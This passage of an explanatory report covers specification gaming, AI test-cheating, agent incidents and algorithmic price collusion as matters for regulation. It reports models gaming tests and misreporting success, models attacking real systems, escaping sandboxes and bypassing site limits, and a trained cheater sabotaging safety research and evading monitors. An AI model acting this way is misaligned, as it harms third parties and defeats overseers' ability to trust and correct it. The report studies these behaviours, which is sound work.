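An insurer's pricing model could run into all three problems. If the regulator checks only renewal prices, the test is narrow. If the regulator sends 100,000 invented customers through the system overnight, the model might be able to tell them from real ones by the time of day or their lack of a claims history. And someone who buys a home policy with poor cover may not find out until a pipe bursts years later.

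### Behaviour that nobody designed

Engineers wrote the code for Volkswagen's switch, so investigators could find it and ask who had approved it. Suppose a manufacturer instead trains a neural network to control an engine. The reward is fuel economy minus a penalty for NOx, but the manufacturer measures NOx only during the official test because road measurements are expensive. The network's many inputs include the steering angle.

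Dirty running lowers the training reward only while the steering wheel is still, so running dirty when the wheel moves saves fuel without penalty. Training could therefore produce much the same behaviour as Volkswagen's software, even if every engineer on the project wanted a clean car. This example is invented, but researchers have observed trained systems exploiting flawed measurements in experiments.

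A ban on intentional circumvention is hard to apply to such a case, because the manufacturer intended only to build an engine that did well on fuel economy and NOx emissions. Prosecutors could argue that the manufacturer should have known what would happen if it measured NOx only during the test. That argument gets stronger as the risk becomes better known, but a court would still have to decide what a careful engineer would have foreseen.

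The EPA's regulation is better placed because the second step of its definition depends on what a device does in normal use. The first step could still cause trouble because it refers to an element of design that senses something for a purpose, and a trained network may have no separate part that fits this description. Disclosure also becomes less useful. The manufacturer cannot list a device it does not know about, and if it lists the whole network, the EPA learns very little.

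On-road testing avoids these difficulties because a regulator can compare emissions in the laboratory and on the road without having to prove what anyone intended. The regulator could also hold the manufacturer responsible for any large gap between the two, whatever the cause. The manufacturer would then have a reason to measure NOx on the road during training, which in this example would remove the incentive that produced the behaviour.

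## What do learned systems do when they are rewarded for a measured result?

An engine controller that learned to run clean only during the official test would be an example of specification gaming, because it would score well while still polluting. Researchers have observed specification gaming in game-playing programs, medical software and the most capable language models. In 2026, language models broke into real companies' computer systems while trying to complete security exercises.

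### How specification gaming develops

In a well-known early case, researchers wanted a boat in the boat-racing video game CoastRunners to finish the race, but they trained it on the game's score, which rises when a boat picks up certain items. The boat sped in circles collecting items and did not complete the race, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

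An example with invented numbers shows how training can lead a boat to circle instead of race. Suppose a boat earns 1,000 points in two minutes by following the course, but 20 points a second, or 2,400 in the same time, by circling in the right place. At first the boat moves almost at random, but occasionally it circles in the right place and its score jumps. The learning algorithm makes the moves that led to the jump more likely, so the boat circles more often in the next game and scores higher. After thousands of games it does little else. The algorithm compares only scores, so its calculations don't take into account whether the boat is racing.

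The same problem can occur when a person judges the result instead of a score. In another early case in Rogero's review, a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball learned to hover in front of it, so that the person watching thought it had grabbed the ball. The problem can also occur without reinforcement learning. Researchers trained a model on labelled chest scans to detect pneumonia, but it learned to recognize scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

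Commercial products have the same problem. In 2026 several versions of ChatGPT developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had trained them with an automatic scorer meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and the scorer happened to give higher scores to text that mentioned mischievous creatures. OpenAI then used some of that text to train further models, which strengthened the habit.

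### When the measure leaves something out

A flawed measure can make people much worse off. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about when this happens. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and resources are limited, so beyond some point nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. The person gives a system an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and the system keeps improving that objective for as long as it can.

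A simple version has two attributes. Suppose an insurer's claims team has 10 hours of staff time a day. It spends a hours paying claims quickly and b hours checking that the amounts are right, so a + b = 10. The value to customers is

ln a + ln b,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Logarithms rise ever more slowly, so the first hour spent on either job matters much more than the ninth. Now suppose that the system assigning the hours gets a reward only for speed, and therefore for a.

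| Hours on speed (a) | Hours on checking (b) | Value to customers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | about 0 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

If the team starts with two hours on speed, the system helps customers at first. Moving a little time to speed adds value at a rate of 1/a and removes it at a rate of 1/b. The rates are equal at five hours on speed, but at nine the gain is about 0.11 per hour moved and the loss is 1. The measured result improves all the way down the table, so a manager who looked only at speed would see steady progress while customers lost nearly everything.

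Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can happen whichever attributes the person includes, as long as at least one is missing. Their theorem has two main conditions. The first is, loosely, that pushing the world too far in any direction eventually makes it impossible or bad. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do serious damage. The example satisfies both, since the value falls without limit as b approaches zero.

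The second condition suggests that a regulator could limit the damage from a bad objective, without correcting it, by setting a legal minimum. If the law required at least one hour of checking a day, the value could not fall below 2.20, however strongly the system optimized for speed. To set such a minimum, the regulator has to know what the objective leaves out.

The paper offers two remedies. One is to make the system hold constant every attribute its objective omits, so that any improvement in the objective is a real improvement. This is hard when nobody has a full list of what matters. The other is to keep changing the objective. In the example, the insurer would reward speed while a is below five hours, then stop or switch to rewarding accuracy. This works only if the system changes things slowly compared with how often people check, does not interfere with their attempts to correct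 it, and never wastes resources. If it might destroy a great deal of accuracy for a tiny gain in speed, the only strategy that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

An objective can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, a theoretical paper from 2025, examines what happens when designers add a small reward for a step towards the goal. Suppose a system earns 100 points for reaching the goal but must then wait about 1,000 rounds before it can try again, an average of about 0.1 points a round. If it also earns 5 points for each round it spends on an intermediate step, it earns 50 times as much by staying there and never reaching the goal. An insurer might make this mistake by adding a small bonus for each complaint its system closes. Closing complaints usually helps customers, but the system could earn the bonus repeatedly by closing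 them without solving the customers' problems.

### Language models that cheat on tests

The boat had no concept of a race, so it could not have known that it was cheating. Language models generally understand what people want from them, but METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) provides some of the clearest evidence that they may cheat anyway. METR, which evaluates AI models, gave them programming and AI research tasks that software scored automatically.

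In one task, METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a fast program. The model found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timing. When METR asked whether this plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. The model got no reward for its score on METR's tests. METR attributes the cheating to a habit carried over from training, where cheating had earned the model rewards.

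How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. METR found that it cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a large set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on another set, RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench partly because it could read the whole scoring program, although the tasks may also have been harder. If seeing the scoring program was the main reason, a regulator that publishes every detail of its test would make the test easier to game.

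METR then changed the instructions for one task and ran each version 20 times.

| Instruction added to the task | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Each instruction was tested in only 20 runs, so a difference of 10 percentage points is two runs, too few to show which instruction works best. None of them worked well, which is reason to doubt that a firm can make an agent behave lawfully by putting a legal standard such as fair value into its prompt. A prompt may work better on tasks where training has not already rewarded the model for doing the opposite.

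People who took the same tests could earn money for high scores, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in the way the models did. This comparison makes the humans look slightly more honest than they were, because they could cheat in easier ways, such as starting the clock late, and a few did. It still suggests that rewarding measured results is riskier with a trained model than with a person, who usually has some scruples.

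Newer models also cheat. Rogero collects figures from several evaluators:

- METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts at tasks in an early version of a test called MirrorCode.
- The coding company Cursor examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a standard programming test. It judged that in 63 per cent of the successful ones, the model had looked up a known solution instead of working one out.
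- In June 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had run on its main set of software tasks. METR did not consider the results a reliable measure of what the model could do.

These percentages are not comparable, because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ. It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's models. ImpossibleBench found the same pattern, except among Claude models, while SpecBench found that more capable models cheated less. Task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. In a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, models that behaved well on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions.

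The true rates may be higher, because evaluators miss some cases. METR checked the same runs by an older model for cheating in two ways, by inspecting unusually high scores and by asking another model to read the transcripts. Both methods found the same two cases, but the transcript reader also found two others, and the score check found one that the reader missed.

Models also cheat outside tests. The research organization Transluce searched records of real coding sessions for cases where models lied about having succeeded or weakened the checks on their work. It judged the behaviour flagrant or serious in its consequences in nearly 2 per cent of the sessions. That rate is much lower than those on the hardest tests, but many people use coding agents every day.

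### Reckless behaviour on real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to other organizations' computer systems. Each happened during a security exercise in which a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but an outside company had misconfigured the exercise and the connection was live. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, as is usual in such tests.

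In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a widely used public code repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite clear evidence that they were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. An unreleased research model stopped when it realized that its target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried several times to abandon its task.

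Anthropic found that the models pursued the task recklessly and tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done. The models were trying to produce the result they had been asked for, and they gave too little weight to everything else.

Anthropic then built simulations of the situation. One set of exercises had no solution within the permitted limits. Another set contained ordinary software tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment it runs in.

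| Claude model | Took a severely harmful action in the security exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newer models do better in the sandbox tests, and Mythos 5.1 shows that even a very capable model can respect this kind of boundary. The security exercise is less reassuring, since the two newest models still did something severely harmful in almost a third of runs. These rates probably overstate the risk in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the tasks were impossible by design. The newest models also caused harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

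In another incident, the UK government's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for its own security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organizations.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers milder cases. Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own web-fetching tool. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government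 websites* (2026) reports that one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

These milder cases may be more useful to a regulator. An insurer is unlikely to ask its pricing agent to attack a computer network, but it may well ask the agent to gather competitors' prices from websites that restrict access. An agent that treats each restriction as an obstacle to the result could break rules its owner never thought to mention.

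### How cheating spreads to other behaviour

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that a language model that learns to cheat on programming tests can begin to misbehave in other ways. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat pervasively. It also began to do things that nobody had rewarded, including sabotaging safety research, disrupting monitoring and cooperating with hackers.

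According to Rogero, further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. A regulator that tested such a model only by chatting with it would therefore miss the behaviour.

Changing the training instructions worked better. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but showed much less of the other misbehaviour. Apparently this is because a model with permission to cheat is still doing as it was told, while cheating against instructions may make it more willing to break other rules. Researchers do not fully understand why the change works, and later experiments have found limits to it.

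Anthropic found more evidence of spreading in September 2026. It built a simplified simulation of an incident from that July, in which OpenAI models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test. None of the eight Claude models in the table above carried out the simulated attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat carried it out in 38 per cent of runs. The error range is roughly 26 to 52 per cent, so the rate is clearly above zero.

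An insurer subject to outcome duties therefore cannot assume that a flawed objective will distort only what it measures. If a claims model learns to close cases without solving them, the firm may also have less reason to trust the model's reports on its own work. However, both experiments used models that researchers had pushed towards cheating, and a narrow pricing model that outputs only numbers has far fewer ways to misbehave.

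### Rewarding the steps instead of the result

If rewarding results encourages cheating, developers could reward good methods instead. Ought made the case for this process-based approach in 2022. People often trust work because they understand how it was done, even if they haven't seen the result tested. Engineers could not launch many versions of the James Webb Space Telescope and keep the design that performed best. They expected it to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan and used well-understood parts.

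For example, a process-based system could investigate whether iron supplements help by searching for studies, checking whether each was a randomized trial on similar people, discarding the weak ones and summarizing the rest. The system gets no reward for reaching a popular or convenient answer, so it has less incentive to distort the search.

Training on results also depends on how soon they arrive, and for some tasks they never do. A developer can learn within minutes whether a video kept someone watching, but it takes decades to learn whether a public policy worked. Ought expects outcome training to make AI good at tasks with quick results first, while training on steps could help with the slow ones. An insurer likewise learns at once whether a customer accepted a price, but may not learn for years whether the insurance was worth having.

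The main objection, which a reader raised in reply to Ought's post on the Alignment Forum, is that any firm using such a system would face strong commercial pressure to train all of it on final results. Ought concedes that this has usually happened. Programs for recognizing images and processing language once had separate, understandable parts, but systems trained as a whole worked much better and replaced them. The reader thought modular systems might still survive because developers can save on training costs by reusing a general-purpose part in many products.

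Mythos 5 is a good example of that pressure. Anthropic had prepared training exercises in which a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. These exercises reward how a model behaves when it cannot get the result, which is part of what Ought wanted. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with the exercises and one without. It released the version without them because its staff found that version much more usable and there was weak evidence that the exercises made models lazy. It now considers leaving them out a mistake.

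A later experiment supports this view. Anthropic took a partly trained version of Mythos 5 and continued its training with a wider set of such exercises. It then tested the models in simulated situations and scored their reasoning from 1 to 10, with higher scores for reasoning more biased towards continuing. The partly trained model averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version with the extra exercises about 2.8. The result suggests that rewarding a model for stopping can reduce recklessness without making the model much less useful, since Anthropic no longer thinks the exercises caused the laziness. But this is one company's test of one model, scored by another model, and it does not show that supervising every step of a complicated task would work.

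A measured process can be gamed too, because a system can learn to produce steps that look right to whoever scores them.

### How far the evidence carries over to law

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare reward functions with incomplete contracts. They call an AI system misaligned whenever the reward it acts on differs from the true welfare of the people who matter. If those people include customers, an insurer's pricing model trained on profit is misaligned even when it does exactly what the insurer wants.

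Rewards and legal duties differ most after the system has acted. The scoring program in METR's test had to give o3 full marks for a program that copied the answer, because it checked only the answer and the time. A judge could decide that the same program was not what anyone had asked for. A court enforcing a duty to provide fair value could also reject a price that satisfied every published check, which is an advantage of broad duties over fixed targets.

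A court ruling doesn't change an insurer's pricing model until someone at the insurer changes the model's objective or the limits on what it may do. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, the court plays the role of a person who occasionally updates the proxy, which protects people only if the updates come quickly enough. The ruling on payment protection insurance took well over a decade, whereas a pricing model's strategy can change every time the insurer retrains it.

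Someone must also notice the problem first. Anthropic missed one of the four incidents when it initially searched about 141,000 transcripts, and it later scanned roughly 481 million. Few insurers keep such detailed records of how their models reach decisions, and a customer who overpays has no transcripts to search.

METR warns that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor cannot detect. It would rather developers use the monitor to find the flaw in the scoring program and then fix it. An insurer could make the same mistake by training its model only on the damages it pays, which could move the overcharge somewhere less visible, as in the earlier example of instalment interest. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring the insurer to find out why the model overcharged and correct its objective, as well as compensate customers.

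Courts would also have difficulty applying a law that depended on what a model intended. In July 2026 Anthropic said that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, as the models' written reasoning suggested. In September it withdrew that explanation as too strong. The reasoning had also misled an automated monitor, which flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. A court that relied on a model's own account of its motives could be misled in the same way. An outcome duty avoids much of this problem because it does not depend on what the model believed.

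## Do pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high?

Unlike an AI model that cheats on a test, a pricing algorithm can harm customers while doing what its owner wants, which is to earn more. Economists have studied the possibility that learning algorithms setting prices for competing sellers could settle on high prices, even though nobody told them to cooperate and they cannot communicate. This would be hard to address under American antitrust law, which generally depends on finding an agreement between firms.

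### The standard experiment

Most of the laboratory work uses a simulated market from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020). Two sellers offer similar products that each cost 1 to make. An algorithm sets each seller's price, and its only objective is that seller's long-run profit. In every round, both sellers set their prices simultaneously, customers choose, and each seller sees both prices and its own profit.

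The share of customers who buy from seller 1 is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1],

where p₁ and p₂ are the prices. The 2 stands for the quality of the products, and the 0.25 for how different they seem to customers. The final 1 accounts for people who buy nothing. Seller 1's profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, derives the two benchmark prices. At the Nash price, neither seller can gain by changing its own price alone. If both sellers charge p and each serves a share q of customers, this requires

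p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − q).

The solution is a price of 1.473, at which each seller serves 47.1 per cent of customers. A monopolist that owned both products would lose less by raising one price, because some customers who left that product would buy the other. Its condition has 1 − 2q in place of 1 − q, which gives a price of 1.925.

| Prices | Seller 1's profit per 100 customers | Seller 2's profit per 100 customers |
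|---|---|---|
| Both charge the Nash price, 1.473 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge the monopoly price, 1.925 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| Seller 1 charges 1.66, seller 2 charges 1.925 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

Both sellers would like to stay in the second row, but each can earn an extra 7.5 by undercutting the other. Tacit collusion solves this problem if each seller expects the other to retaliate. Suppose seller 2 would answer any cut by charging the Nash price for ever. Seller 1 then gains 7.5 once and loses 11.4 in every later round. If it values a unit of profit next round at δ units now, the later losses are worth 11.4 × δ/(1 − δ), so undercutting does not pay when

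δ ≥ 7.5/(7.5 + 11.4), or about 0.4.

Experimenters usually set δ at 0.95, so the threat would be more than enough to deter a price cut. The threat is weaker if seller 2 might not notice the cut. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the 11.4 in this condition is then multiplied by ρ, the probability that seller 2 notices. If seller 2 notices one cut in ten, δ has to be at least 0.87.

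The collusion index measures how far prices have moved from the competitive benchmark towards monopoly:

(average price − 1.473)/(1.925 − 1.473).

An average price of 1.70 gives an index of 0.5. Some researchers put profits in the formula instead of prices, and the two versions can differ a lot. If both sellers charge 1.70, the profit version is 0.71.

### What Calvano and colleagues found

Calvano and colleagues gave each seller a simple form of reinforcement learning called Q-learning. The algorithm keeps a table with one row for each pair of prices the sellers might have charged in the last round, and one column for each price it could charge next. With 15 possible prices, that makes 225 rows and 15 columns. Each cell holds an estimate of long-run profit, and after every round the algorithm updates the cell it has just used:

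new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate in the next row).

If the old estimate is 5.0, the profit is 0.3 and the best estimate in the next row is 5.2, the new estimate is 5.04. The algorithm usually charges the price with the highest estimate in its row. Sometimes it tries a price at random, but less and less often, and eventually it stops.

After training, the sellers' profits averaged 85 per cent of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues then forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round. The other algorithm cut its price too, and over the next few rounds both returned to their earlier prices. This looked like tacit collusion, in which sellers punish a price cut and then forgive it.

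The result is easy to reproduce. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms in the same market and found an average collusion index of 0.67, measured on prices. When one seller was forced to cut its price, the other seller's price fell in 1,013 of the pairs, by 0.30 on average. Prices returned to their earlier pattern in 98 per cent of pairs, typically within about five rounds.

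### Collusion or poor learning

Economists disagree about why prices stay high. Abada and Lambin, among others, argue that the algorithms have not experimented enough. Suppose, to simplify, that each seller can charge only 1.473 or 1.925 and ignores past prices. Early in training, both often charge 1.473 together, and each records a profit of about 22 for that price. Later, both happen to charge 1.925, and each records about 34. If experiments stop then, neither seller tries the low price again, so neither discovers that it would earn about 37 by charging 1.473 while the other charges 1.925.

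*Learning to Charge More (2025)* proves that standard Q-learning can lock in high prices once experimentation ends, and gives a minimum probability that this happens. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes tested a remedy for short-sighted algorithms by having them update their estimates for prices the seller did not charge as well as the one it did. Prices in their simulations fell to the competitive level. In the simplified example, this change would lead each seller to record 37 for the low price and switch to it. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition (2024)* cites simulations in which Q-learning with enough random experiments showed no collusion.

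Computer scientists call this kind of failure regret. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) defines regret per round as the gap between what an algorithm earned and what the best single action would have earned in hindsight. A seller that keeps charging 1.925 while its competitor does the same has a regret of 7.5 per 100 customers, because it could have earned more by charging 1.66. Hartline notes that Q-learning without a memory of past prices is related to "follow the leader", which always takes the action with the best record so far. This rule can do badly when other players change their behaviour.

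Lopes de Moraes and De Losso looked for punishment directly by stopping the learning and examining the finished strategies. When they forced one seller to raise its price, the other usually cut its own, just as it did after a price cut. Epivent and Lambin had found this earlier. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, prices ended in the same pattern from every possible starting point. Prices in those pairs would have returned to that pattern after any disturbance, so their return after a forced cut is weak evidence of punishment.

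The best evidence against punishment comes from Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who calculated the most profitable sequence of prices against each trained opponent and found that it raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average. The high prices lasted because neither algorithm had found that sequence. In the same study, a one-round price cut lost money in 92 per cent of pairs, as the collusion account predicts. Calvano and colleagues, using a different measure, had reported that about half of their runs reached an equilibrium. They later defended their interpretation, partly because the high prices depend on how much weight the algorithms give future profit.

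Collusion also depended heavily on which partners the algorithms had trained with. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each algorithm with one it had not trained with, the collusion index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. In a similar exchange by Calvano and colleagues, in which the algorithms kept learning, profits fell from 85 per cent of the way to the monopoly level to about 20 per cent, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds. But Eschenbaum and colleagues found that high prices can survive a change of partner if each algorithm's only input is its own last price.

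This evidence weakens the claim that the algorithms learn to threaten one another, but customers pay the high prices either way. The explanation affects how long high prices would last. A seller that bought a better learning algorithm could profit by breaking a lock-in, but not if its rivals' algorithms retaliated.

Training time is a more practical objection. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained each pair for 2 million rounds, which would take more than 5,000 years at one price change a day. A firm could train its algorithm in a simulation, but the algorithm would then face real competitors it had never trained against. Language models avoid the long training period because their developers have already trained them.

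### Sellers run by language models

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in the same market. They first checked that it could find the best price without a competitor, which it did within 100 rounds. In the main experiment, each seller's prompt contained its cost, the last 100 rounds of prices and its own results, and notes it had written for itself in the previous round. The prompt didn't explain how demand worked or mention that the competitor was a computer. The main instruction was to maximize long-run profit.

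The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times for 300 rounds per run. Both versions encouraged the seller to explore different strategies. The first added that the seller should not take actions that "undermine profitability". The second said that the seller could use risky or aggressive options to gather data, and that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

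Prices exceeded the Nash level under both versions. Under the second version, they averaged 1.69 in the last 50 rounds, an index of about 0.48. The first version produced significantly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits close to the monopoly level. Sellers with the first version also answered "yes" all 20 times when the researchers asked whether undercutting sells more, so the second version's reminder about lower prices added no new information. A firm could easily choose the first version without thinking about its competitors.

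Fish and colleagues then looked for a reason in the sellers' written plans. Plans under the first version mentioned price wars more often, nearly always as something to avoid. To test whether these words affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulations to an early round, replaced a seller's plan and let the seller choose again.

| Replacement plan | Decisions tested | Average change in price |
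|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | 3,024 | +0.039 |
| Undercut the competitor | 4,032 | −0.038 |

Each change is less than a tenth of the distance from the Nash price to the monopoly price, but it applies to a single decision. The researchers also erased the seller's other notes each time, which could have affected prices by itself, but the two plans moved prices in opposite directions, so their content must have mattered. It is less clear how much worries about price wars explain, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned one.

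Changing the instructions to reduce collusion can fail unexpectedly. In theory, sellers that care less about the future should find it harder to keep prices high, so Fish and colleagues added a statement to the second version of the instructions that profit received sooner is always better. The average price stayed almost the same, at 1.685, and the plans became 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. Asking the model about collusion does not help much either. When a user asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not.

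### Newer models

Garra repeated the experiment in 2026 with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and got results much closer to competition than GPT-4's. Under the first version of the instructions, 76 per cent of runs ended above the Nash price, but only about 5 per cent ended above the monopoly price. Under the second version, the average price was slightly below the Nash price, so the wording still had a clear effect.

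Garra's results also don't consistently support the idea that retaliation keeps prices high. In the original experiment, sellers under the first version had higher prices and reacted more to competitors, changing their price by about 10 per cent of the competitor's last price change, compared with 2 per cent under the second. With DeepSeek the figures were 8 and 17 per cent, so the sellers that reacted more had lower prices. Prices had mostly settled by the rounds that Garra analysed, so these figures are a poor guide to how the sellers arrived at those prices.

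Other recent models still price high. Fish and colleagues reran the first version in February 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, and the average price was 1.79. The index was 0.70 for prices but only 0.43 for profits. In this market, the profit index is higher than the price index when both sellers charge the same price between the benchmarks, so some sellers must have charged more than the monopoly price, or noticeably different prices from each other. Customers paid too much in those runs, but the sellers earned less than they could have.

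*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) compared cheap models from four companies in a market with four sellers, where the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Each combination of models played 20 times, for 200 rounds each time.

| Model running all four sellers | Average price | Collusion index (profits) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 0.72 |
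| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −0.15 |

GPT-5 nano's index was negative because its prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers bought nothing, not because of competitive pricing. This was bad for everybody, and a regulator that looked only at profits would miss the high prices.

High prices in Lee's markets seem to result more from the models' opening prices than from any threat of retaliation. Every Gemini seller opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both well above the monopoly price. Most sellers lowered their prices during the first 30 rounds and then almost stopped changing them. After that, sellers run by either model responded to a new undercut by cutting their own price only about one time in five. Four of the 20 Gemini markets settled at the opening price of 3.00, which the sellers' notes described as a stable cooperative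 equilibrium.

### When sellers differ

In most of the early experiments, all the sellers used the same algorithm. Real competitors may buy different software, give it different instructions and have different data. Keppo and colleagues tested such differences with an open DeepSeek model in the two-seller market, running each combination ten times.

| Sellers | Average price | Above the two-seller Nash price |
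|---|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one that values only current profit | 1.62 | 10% |
| One that sees its competitor's past prices, one that does not | 1.58 | 7% |
| One large model, one smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
| One language model, one Q-learning algorithm that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |

Differences in patience and data reduced the price rise by more than half, in line with the theory of retaliation. A difference in model size had little effect, because the larger model tended to set a high price and the smaller one followed. The language model and the Q-learning algorithm never settled on a common price. The figure for that pair is the lower of the two prices in the last round, so it may understate what customers paid.

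Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of sellers. The average price rose to 2.00 with three patient sellers, then fell to 1.63 with four and 1.51 with five. They conclude that more competitors break up collusion, and report that five sellers charged only 3 per cent above the competitive level. But they compared every market with the Nash price for two sellers. Lee calculates that the Nash price for four sellers is 1.33, so a price of 1.63 is about 23 per cent above it. The same formula gives a Nash price of roughly 1.31 for five sellers, so their price was about 15 per cent above it. Adding a fourth and fifth seller did lower prices, but prices stayed further above the competitive level than Keppo and colleagues report.

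Lee found that mixing models does not reliably make markets more competitive. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance. A market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers reached 0.73, compared with 0.24 for DeepSeek alone, because Gemini's high opening price raised prices across the market. The DeepSeek sellers then charged slightly less than the Gemini sellers and earned more. Only the market with one seller of each model was clearly more competitive, with an index of 0.02. A rule requiring competitors to use different software could therefore raise prices in some markets.

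### Sellers that update at different times

In the standard experiment, both sellers change their prices at the same moment, which happens in few real markets. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) let two Q-learning sellers update their prices at random times and varied how often the updates coincided.

The effect of update timing depended on what price information the algorithms received. Algorithms that had no memory of past prices, or that received only the competitor's average price since their own last update, kept prices high only when their updates often coincided. Algorithms that received the competitor's current price kept prices high even when the updates were independent. Firms can often collect current prices from competitors' websites, so different update times may not protect customers in online markets.

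Fuel markets are a rough comparison. Since 2001, Western Australia has required petrol stations to make their prices public and to change them once a day, all at the same time. Conjeaud and colleagues report that most academic studies link this policy to higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany also publishes petrol prices but lets stations change them at any time, and researchers there found that publication increased competition. The two markets differ in many other ways, so the timing of price changes may not explain the different results.

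### Software that ignores competitors

Many firms use simpler pricing software than any tested in these experiments. It estimates from past sales how demand responds to the firm's own price, then sets the price that looks most profitable. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) shows that such software can reach monopoly prices without accounting for competitors.

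An invented example shows how. Suppose production costs nothing and seller 1 sells

100 − 2p₁ + p₂

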